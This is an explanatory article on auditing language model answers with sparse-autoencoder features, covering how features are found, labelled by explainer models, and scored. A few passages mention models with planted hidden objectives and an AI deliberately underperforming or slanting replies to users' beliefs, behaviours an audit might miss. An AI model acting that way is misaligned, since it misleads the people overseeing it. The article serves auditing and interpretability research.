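# Auditing a language model's answers with interpretability features: misinformation, bias and compliance

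## What is a feature, and how would an auditor use one?

An activation audit checks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, have built tools that split those numbers into thousands or millions of features. Each feature gets a short label, such as "legal language" or "medical misinformation". Some companies and researchers want to use the labels for oversight, with a person taking a closer look at any answer the model wrote while a warning feature was active.

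Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, describes the typical audit of an AI model as examining pairs of inputs and outputs for patterns of error or bias. This kind of behavioural test needs only "black-box" access, meaning that the auditor can send in questions and read the replies. An activation audit needs "white-box" access to the model's internals, which conflicts with the developer's concerns about intellectual property, security and privacy.

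The auditor may be looking for any of three faults. Misinformation is a false claim asserted as true, and it can appear in a single sentence. Bias is different treatment of different groups, so the auditor usually has to compare at least two answers to see it, such as the answers to the same loan application under two names. A compliance failure is a breach of a stated rule, such as a clinic's instruction that its chatbot must never recommend a dose, so the auditor has to know the rule to judge whether an answer breaks it.

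As a running example, a user asks a chatbot whether high-dose vitamin D cures measles, which it does not. Answer A says that it does, and answer B explains why the claim is false. The auditor has a feature labelled "medical misinformation" and looks up how active the feature was during each answer.

Suppose a feature labelled "medical misinformation" was active during answer A. The auditor can be confident of that because it is a measurement. The label is a hypothesis about what the feature responds to in the model, and whether answer A is bad is a question about medicine. People often treat these as one claim, but an exact measurement doesn't show that the label is right, and the answer can be fine even when the label is roughly right.

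### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a token's list, using the lists for that token and the tokens before it. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

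An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, worked with five fairly small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which each activation holds 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers, so a 200-token answer about vitamin D produces 6,400 activations, or roughly 26 million unexplained numbers.

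### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

The natural place to look for meaning is the neuron, a unit inside a layer that outputs a single number. Early work found that some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Such neurons are harder for an auditor to interpret than ones that respond only to measles or only to false claims.

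The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is active only rarely (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If Hebrew text and measles seldom appear together, the two concepts can share neurons and rarely interfere with each other. This sharing makes it harder to interpret neurons one at a time.

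In late 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged that account, arguing that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its own classic examples. The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood.

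Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some independent support for Cammarata's side. They judged neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the model's output, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, concede that some neurons are polysemantic. For an auditor, the dispute is about whether to read neurons or features. Reading neurons would avoid the expense of training a separate tool, but somebody would still have to label them, as with features, and check whether the model's answer is false.

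### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second, much smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. A feature, in this setting, is a direction in the space of activations that is supposed to stand for one concept. The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a value for every feature in the dictionary:

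$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$$

Each row of $W_e$ is one feature's encoder direction, $b_e$ holds one bias per feature, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

$$\hat{h} = D z + b_d$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the sum, and $b_d$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers over a very large collection of activations, so as to make the following loss small on average:

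$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature values and so discourages having many features active at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss. If $\lambda$ were zero, the SAE could copy activations through a mixture of features that nobody could interpret, and if it were too large, the SAE would switch every feature off.

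A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation have three numbers, $h = (2, 1, 0)$, and let the "medical misinformation" feature have encoder direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and bias $-0.5$. Then

$$z = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 - 0.5 = 1.5.$$

If the auditor has set the alarm threshold at 1.0, this token triggers the alarm. Suppose the decoder direction is also $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The feature then contributes $1.5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.9, 1.2, 0)$ to the rebuilt activation, leaving $(1.1, -0.2, 0)$ for other features to account for.

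Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues were among the first to apply the method to language models, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons and built dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. In May 2024, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

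Newer SAEs often replace the penalty with another way of enforcing sparsity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. For example, TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and JumpReLU learns the level at which a feature switches on. They also note that the scale of feature values depends on how the builder normalises the decoder. A value of 1.5 can therefore mean different things in different SAEs, so an auditor cannot reuse one SAE's alarm level for another.

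Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations accurately from few features. The loss doesn't measure whether those features match human concepts, so researchers have to check that afterwards. Labels are also added after training, usually by another language model that reads passages on which the feature was strongly active. The reconstruction is also far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An audit that examines only features would miss whatever information the SAE failed to reconstruct.

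### The audit, step by step

In its simplest form the procedure has six steps, and each involves a choice that can change the result.

1. Choose a model, a layer and a dictionary. An SAE belongs to one layer of one model, so these choices come as a package. Wu and Che read activations 60% of the way up the stack. The text used to train the dictionary matters too: Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one.

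2. Run the answers. The auditor feeds the question and the answer through the model, records the activation for every token at the chosen layer, and passes each one through the encoder. This works on finished answers as well as live ones, because an activation depends only on the text up to that point. It does have to be the same model. If a different model reads the text, the features describe the reader's processing and not the writer's.

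3. Pool over tokens. The result so far is one value per token, and the auditor wants one per answer. Say that five tokens of answer A give 0, 0, 1.5, 0.6 and 0. The maximum is 1.5 and the mean is 0.42. It also matters which tokens count. The user's question already contains the false claim about measles, so pooling over the whole conversation could set off the alarm before the chatbot has written anything.

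4. Apply a threshold. With the alarm at 1.0, answer A trips it under maximum pooling and passes under the mean. A sensible auditor sets the level using answers that experts have already graded. A lower one catches more bad answers and wrongly flags more good ones.

5. Read the labels. An auditor with one feature in mind looks up that feature. An auditor with an open question lists whichever features were most active and reads their labels, which can mean thousands of entries for a single answer, many of them about punctuation or grammar.

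6. Report. Diakopoulos asks that an audit be clear about the scope of its questions, the thresholds it used and any limits in its sampling. For an activation audit that means recording the model version, layer, dictionary, pooling rule and alarm level next to the result. "Feature labelled 'medical misinformation' reached 1.5 against a threshold of 1.0" is a finding that someone else can check. "Answer A contains misinformation" is a further conclusion, and it needs a medical source.

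In medicine, *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper by clinicians and researchers, recommends using SAEs to audit a model's output after the fact. But it warns that features alone cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

### One answer or a whole model

The six steps above are for judging a single answer. An auditor can also use the same methods to check whether the model has a tendency, perhaps a hidden one, that its owners should know about. This requires a set of prompts chosen to bring out the tendency. The result describes how the model usually behaves on those prompts, so it cannot establish whether a particular answer given to a patient was sound.

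*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours. The auditor is an AI agent, and one of its tools returns features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B for 50 fixed prompts. At each token, the tool keeps the 50 strongest features. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removes those whose labels concern syntax or other low-level matters. It then scores how coherent the remaining features are at each position, and the tool drops positions that score below 0.4. This filtering makes the list readable, but because it relies on the labels, it may remove a mislabelled feature before the auditor sees it.

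Wu and Che audit a new model by comparing it with reference models. They train one shared dictionary of 65,536 features on four reference models, label the features once, and then fit a linear map that expresses the new model's activations in terms of those features. They train a separate SAE on whatever the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct, which is where they expect to find anything peculiar to the new model. To test this, they planted odd objectives in two models, including loyalty to a fictional dessert brand and a belief in Ptolemaic epicycles. The separate SAE ranked the planted objective first in all six runs. Planted objectives are easier to find than unintended faults, however, because the researchers know what they are looking for.

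Their rules of evidence are stricter than the basic procedure. They treat automatic labels as hypotheses, and they write that "Prompt-active alone is not enough." A feature that is active on a prompt counts as evidence about the new model only if something else supports it. For example, the feature could also contribute strongly to the new model's own activations, match the difference in behaviour under investigation, or change the output when the auditor alters it.

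### Probes, steering, ablation and the scores

Auditors have two standard ways to change a feature's value during the model's computation, steering and ablation. To steer, the auditor multiplies the feature's decoder direction $d$ by a chosen strength $\gamma$ and adds the result to the activation. To ablate the feature, the auditor subtracts its current contribution, $z\,d$, from the activation. In the toy example, steering with strength 2 turns $(2, 1, 0)$ into $(3.2, 2.6, 0)$ and raises the feature's value from 1.5 to 3.5. Ablation turns $(2, 1, 0)$ into $(1.1, -0.2, 0)$ and reduces the value to zero. The model then continues its computation from the altered activation, and the auditor compares the new answer with the old one.

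Lamsiyah and colleagues point out a problem with experiments that edit feature values and then replace the real activation with the SAE's full reconstruction. The change in the answer then reflects both the edit and the SAE's reconstruction error. Adding or subtracting only the one feature's contribution, as above, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

The main alternative to a ready-made feature is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Like the encoder, a probe multiplies the activation by a direction, adds a bias and compares the result with a threshold, but its direction is learned from the labels. To build a probe for medical misinformation, the auditor would collect answers that doctors had marked true or false and train the probe to find the direction that best separates the two groups. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can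 find only a concept that somebody has already defined well enough to label. They also note that a probe detects a correlation, so the model may not use the direction it finds.

Three scores describe how well any of these detectors performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".)

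Suppose an auditor has five answers about measles. Two contain misinformation and score 1.5 and 0.7 on the feature; three are sound and score 1.2, 1.1 and 0.2. With a threshold of 1.0, the feature flags three answers. It flags one of the two bad answers, so sensitivity is 50%. One of the three flagged answers is bad, so precision is 33%. AUROC is calculated by comparing each bad answer with each sound one. The bad answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.67. Moving the threshold can change sensitivity and precision but not AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. Precision also falls when bad answers are rare, even if the detector is no worse.

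### What supporters hope for

One attraction of features is that checking them takes little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and checking one feature takes a single multiplication for each number in the activation. Running all 65,536 features of a dictionary like Wu and Che's on an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 270 million multiplications per token, a few percent of what an 8-billion-parameter model already does to produce that token. Training the dictionary is the expensive step. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* puts the computing cost of training one SAE at $1,000 or more, and above $10,000 once a team tries several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Those figures cover one layer of one model and don't include paying specialists to check the labels.

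Supporters also hope to discover problems that nobody thought to list. A behavioural test finds only the faults its questions bring out, and a probe needs labelled examples of the fault. An SAE's dictionary of features is built without a list of faults, so an auditor can scan the active features and may find a problem they weren't looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They find the SAE more compelling when a reusable vocabulary of features helps with discovery or with many different questions.

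The most ambitious hope is that features will reveal what the text does not show. Sharkey and colleagues list behaviours that a reader of answers could miss, such as deliberately underperforming on a test or slanting a reply to suit the user's beliefs. The worry has grown with newer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

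This is a good reason to want to see inside a model, but it is weaker evidence that labelled features let an auditor do so. Lindsey's team has itself moved away from trying to decompose models completely, towards monitoring and investigations that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

Sharkey and colleagues make a more modest case for starting now. They concede that it may be hard to tell a feature that recognises deception from one that helps cause it, but argue that a detector that flags both will still catch the second kind. Similarly, an alarm that flagged both vitamin D answers would at least send answer A to a human reviewer. The reviewer would also have to read answer B, and how tolerable that is depends on how many answers like B the chatbot writes for every answer like A.

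## How does a feature get its name?

A dictionary may hold millions of features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers have a second language model, called the explainer, name them. The label "medical misinformation" next to answer A is the explainer's summary of passages on which the feature was active.

### From passages to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, five months before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, and applied it to single neurons. The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the first step, in which the explainer receives a run of tokens with the neuron's activation on each and briefly states what the neuron responds to. OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Most of the labels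 scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of what the neuron did when it was most active.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features. They run 10 million tokens of general text through the model, in pieces of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active. For each feature they pick 40 passages, each 32 tokens long (roughly two dozen words). The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives the passages with the active tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed afterwards. Its reply, a phrase or a sentence, is stored as the feature's label. In one illustration the passages include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting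 directional movement or change".

Automated labelling costs about $200 per million features. At that price, labelling the 34 million features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $6,800, so hardly anyone labels by hand.

The label depends on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that when it sees only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the label is often concise and specific but misses the feature's weaker activations. When the passages are sampled from every tenth of the activation range, the label can be too broad to be useful. Suppose the strongest passages for one feature are all about a vaccine hoax, and the weaker ones are about miracle diets and horoscopes. The explainer might write "vaccine hoaxes" from the strongest passages and "dubious claims" from the whole range. An auditor who has only the label can't tell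 which passages it was based on.

The passages are also short, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer text. This is a limitation with misinformation, because an article may quote a false claim in one paragraph and refute it in the next.

Recent work uses much the same method but chooses examples more carefully. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples for each feature and five from each quarter of its activation range. Each example ends at the token in question and includes up to 32 tokens before it. Two models from different companies write one-sentence labels and test each other's labels. Tigges and colleagues label neurons using AI agents that run experiments before settling on a description. Using these descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly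 than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

Another problem is that free-text labels can be vague and inconsistent. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an explainer that writes labels in a small structured language. These labels were as accurate as free-text ones, and shorter and more consistent.

Other researchers then reuse the stored labels, sometimes as an answer key. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) graded a model's descriptions of features against existing automatic labels. When its researchers reviewed the apparent errors, they traced 43.5% to poor labels and 27% to the model.

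### One feature, two labels

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows the kind of labels an auditor gets. For example, feature 44568 in a dictionary for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has two labels. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "medical treatments". OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a longer label about "words naming or listing medical treatments and interventions", with medications, procedures and therapy as examples. The two models used different labelling methods, so the difference may come from the model or the method.

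The short label describes a topic, while the long one describes a kind of word, and a text can contain one without the other. Suppose a patient has been asking a clinic's chatbot about vitamin D, and it replies, "Two a day with food, and double it if the rash spreads." The reply is about treatment and breaks the clinic's rule against recommending doses, but it names no treatment. If the feature tracks the topic, it should be active. If it tracks treatment words, it may well be inactive, and an auditor relying on the short label would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had not discussed treatment. A list of drug names in a company's annual report could cause the opposite mistake.

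For the measles question, the feature should be active on answers A and B under either label, because both answers mention vitamin D as a treatment.

Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that each feature promotes most. For this feature, they include a Thai syllable, a Japanese character and "BuilderFactory", a programming term. None is obviously related to medicine, and all the weights are small. The feature may act mainly through later layers, with little direct effect on the next word.

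### Labels from the output

That list of tokens is the raw material for another way of naming features. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a good description should cover what a feature does to the model's output as well as what activates it. Their cheapest method, VocabProj, takes the feature's decoder direction $d$ and computes

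$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d).$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally converts the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result $w$ has one number per token, high for tokens the feature promotes and low for those it suppresses. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label. A second method, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

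One of their features is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. A good label has to account for both patterns, which together suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed tests on both inputs and outputs. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. So an input label can be accurate and still leave out how the feature affects the model's output.

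Suppose a compliance auditor wants to know whether a health chatbot attaches disclaimers to its advice, and searches for a suitable feature. Neuronpedia has one for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "mentions of disclaimers and conditions related to a healthcare platform". The tokens it promotes most are ".gov", "Office", "federal", "Bureau" and ".nih", the last presumably from the web address of the US National Institutes of Health. The feature may have more to do with official American websites than with disclaimers. The token list isn't enough to tell, but it gives the auditor a reason to look at more passages before using the feature.

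Shone and Dunlap found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where one neuron adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label, written from the inputs, doesn't mention John.

Output labels can also describe features that the usual pipeline cannot label. In some dictionaries for the model Gemma 2, up to 29% of features never activated on the text used for labelling. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the tokens that such features promote. These prompts activated 62% of the features they tried in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in another part of the network.

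The method cannot describe a feature that no word in the vocabulary expresses, such as one that tracks position in a sentence. Some tools for reading tokens from internal activations also depend on the text used to fit them. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one such tool on English and again on Chinese. At one layer of one model, the two versions disagreed about the top token for every prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the best results by giving the explainer both inputs and outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise uses a mixture of passages, automatic labels and output tokens to choose neurons for safety work.

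### Labels from a dataset

Some auditors start with two sets of text and look for the features that best separate them. Tatsat and Shater (2026) did this at the bank Barclays in *Beyond the Black Box*. To predict when an AI agent needs to call an external tool, such as a market-data service, they looked for features that separated steps needing a tool from steps that didn't. They then had a language model label the top features from the passages that activated them most strongly.

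The labels included "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "high-freq common words, punctuation". None of them is about needing a tool. Two of the five leading features for one model also appeared in its list for a different question, how risky the tool call would be. Tatsat and Shater call their labels "brief interpretability anchors" and use Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. If they had named the features after the dataset, as "tool needed", readers would not have learned how loose the connection was.

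An auditor might name a feature "medical misinformation" because it best separates a set of hoaxes from a set of reliable medical articles. If the hoaxes contain more exclamation marks, the feature may be responding to those instead.

Developers can choose the concepts before training instead of naming features afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, the output has to pass through a layer of units, each trained to represent a concept on a fixed list. People mark examples of each concept, and their marking instructions define it, whereas an automatic label comes with no such definition. However, somebody has to build or retrain the model, and the audit covers only the concepts on the list. The name also may not fit what the unit learns. For example, if all the marked examples of misinformation concern vaccines, the unit may learn to recognise vaccines instead.

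### Would single neurons be easier to name?

The late-2026 argument over neurons is partly about naming. Cammarata, whose essay gave the 90% estimate, also started the 2023 OpenAI project, which by its most generous measure found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that many apparently unrelated responses develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

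Cammarata acknowledges that whether that counts as one function or two is a matter of judgment, and calls the 90% figure a rough guide that depends on how weak activations are treated. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap, who did their work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, largely side with Cammarata, but Anthropic's researchers do not all share this view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) treats neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features in ways that depend on context.

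inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that Goodfire's figures for how few neurons matter on each token come from a single model. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each must keep per token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. That is a lot of labels to read for one token, even if every label is right. A study of the 90% claim itself is still to come.

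### Why the label is a hypothesis

An ordinary automatic label for any kind of unit is a guess about the inputs that activate it, usually those that activate it most. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its labels "are simply describing a correlation" and could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, make the same point about SAE features and note that Anthropic researchers have described automatic labels as hypotheses.

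The label "medical misinformation" is especially easy to get wrong. The table below lists three features that could plausibly receive it, each with an invented passage of the kind that would activate it strongly. The last two columns assume that answers A and B are both calmly written.

| What the feature responds to | A strong passage | Answer A (false) | Answer B (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoaxes | "the measles cure your doctor is hiding" | active | silent |
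| Articles debunking hoaxes | "no evidence that vitamin D cures measles" | silent | active |
| Alarmed writing about vaccines | "what are they injecting into our children?" | silent | silent |

An explainer given 40 passages like any of these could reasonably write "medical misinformation", since that is their subject. But an auditor could mistake the name of the subject for a judgment that the text itself is misinformation. An alarm based on the debunking feature would then flag the correct answer and pass the false one.

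A convincing pattern among a feature's top-scoring passages is weak evidence that its name is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. They showed people the sentences that scored highest on single coordinates of the model's activations, and people found a pattern in 80% of the sets. People also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate got three confident but incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection of text. SAE features are not random directions, so they may well do better, but a pattern in the top passages is not enough to show that they do.

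A label can be wrong in a cruder way than confusing hoaxes with fact-checks. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that tracks the token "coff", so it also activates on "coffins". *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that a label about content implies the feature should respond to that content however it is written. A feature that tracks a fragment of spelling will not do this.

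People who review labels don't always catch such problems. In *DECODE* (2026), a feature labeled "references to 'state'" looked fine until a reviewer read it beside a second feature, which was active on "station", "static", "Stanford" and apparently every other word beginning with "sta" except "state". The machine's suggestions also influenced reviewers when the passages were ambiguous. One reviewer took a suggestion as a candidate label, then went back to the passages and found several that didn't fit.

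The basic recipe gives the explainer only passages on which the feature was active, so the explainer can't learn where the feature is inactive. To choose between the three readings of "medical misinformation", it needs passages that fit some readings but not others, such as a calm false claim or a fact-check that doesn't quote a hoax. In a similar approach in 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 propose counterexamples to its own labels and revise the labels after seeing how the neuron responded, and the scores went up.

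## How are labels tested, and how often do they fail?

Researchers test a label by using it to predict which texts activate the feature. The predictions usually come from another language model, called the scorer, which is given only the label. If "medical misinformation" describes a feature well, the scorer's predictions should be accurate.

### The standard scores

The oldest test is simulation, which OpenAI introduced with its automatic labels in 2023. A scorer reads the label and a passage, then guesses how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the five tokens of "vitamin D cures measles overnight" have real activations of 0, 0, 1.5, 0.6 and 0. A scorer that guesses 0, 1, 8, 5 and 0 gets 0.97, because correlation ignores the difference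 in scale.

Paulo and colleagues, who built the open-source labelling pipeline, use two simpler tests. In detection, the scorer reads the label and a mixed set of texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. If five of ten texts activate the feature and the scorer sorts eight of the ten correctly, the score is 0.8. Guessing would give about 0.5.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to decide whether the marks show where the feature was active or are random. With a good label, it should accept "vitamin D «cures» measles" and reject "«vitamin» D cures measles". According to *DECODE*, a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label has the general subject right but misses which words matter.

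### How a bad label gets a good score

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes how a label that is too broad can still get a perfect score. Its example is a hypothetical neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed a label's simulation score from ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. This label makes a mistake only where "2001" appears. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

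Detection has the same weakness. Suppose a feature activates only on vaccine hoaxes and its label is "medical misinformation". The scorer receives five vaccine hoaxes and five random pages about recipes and football, and sorts all ten correctly. None of the ten makes a false claim about vitamins, so the test cannot show that the feature would fail to activate on answer A.

A label can also pass a test even though it is too narrow. For example, a feature may respond to dubious claims in general but most strongly to vaccine hoaxes. A test that uses only the passages with the strongest activations will then confirm the label "vaccine hoaxes". Drawing test passages from the whole activation range makes this mistake easier to catch.

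Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find that automatic labels tend to be too broad. They replace the random non-activating texts used in scoring with non-activating sentences that resemble the ones that activate the feature. For a feature labelled "medical misinformation", these could be false health claims that don't activate it. A scorer relying on the label would wrongly predict that they do, which would lower the label's score. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) penalises breadth more directly, with a scoring prompt that gives a "vague umbrella label" 2 out of 5.

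Test results also depend on the scoring formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ranked 17 scoring rules on two versions of GPT-2. Correlation came first both times, while accuracy came 13th and 14th. Accuracy is a poor guide for rare features because always predicting "inactive" is right for nearly every text. Correlation fell to 15th when the test used a mix of top-activating and random passages, as OpenAI's original score did.

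The scorer's judgement seems to be a smaller problem than the choice of texts. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5-mini's work on 30 features and agreed with 97.3% of its predictions about which texts would activate them. The resulting label scores matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.74. Labels that also describe a feature's effect on the output leave more room for disagreement. *From Input to Output* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro judge such labels for 250 features. The two models agreed on whether a label passed 87% of the time when it described only the output, and 80% of the time when it had to connect input and output.

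### Testing labels on new text

Huang and colleagues took 300 of OpenAI's neuron labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether they fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

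On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the texts that fit its label (its sensitivity, if an auditor uses it as a detector), and only 50% of the texts that activated it fit the label (its precision). Huang and colleagues swap these two terms because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and on "Philadelphia is where the Declaration of Independence", but not on a sentence about Thursday. Another, labelled as responding to colour words, was not active on "magenta".

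The labels did better than chance. Their average F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random. But within this top group, labels with higher simulation scores were not better; the correlation with F1 was −0.1. These were single neurons in a 2019 model, so the percentages are weak evidence about SAE features today. But any score that relies on top passages and random ones has the same flaw as this test.

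Tian, Tian and Hu tested SAE features in a different way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) asks how reliably a feature activates on new texts that resemble its own examples. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature.
2. Give them to GPT-4.1-mini, without the label, and have it write ten similar ones.
3. Run the new passages through the model and the SAE.
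4. Count the share that activate the feature.

A feature labeled "watermelon", for instance, should be active on new sentences about watermelon sorbet and watermelon-eating contests. If it is active on seven of ten such sentences, its sensitivity is 70%.

In a dictionary of about a million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Most of these did well on new passages written by GPT-4.1-mini, but 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of them, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Raters who didn't know which passages were which judged 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. This suggests that the failures mostly reflect the features and not bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini.

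The 6% figure is optimistic for an auditor, for two reasons. First, Tian and colleagues left out the label because including it made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to overly general labels. An auditor who has only the label should therefore expect more misses. Second, they dropped features that appeared fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. A feature for something as specific as medical misinformation could easily be among those removed.

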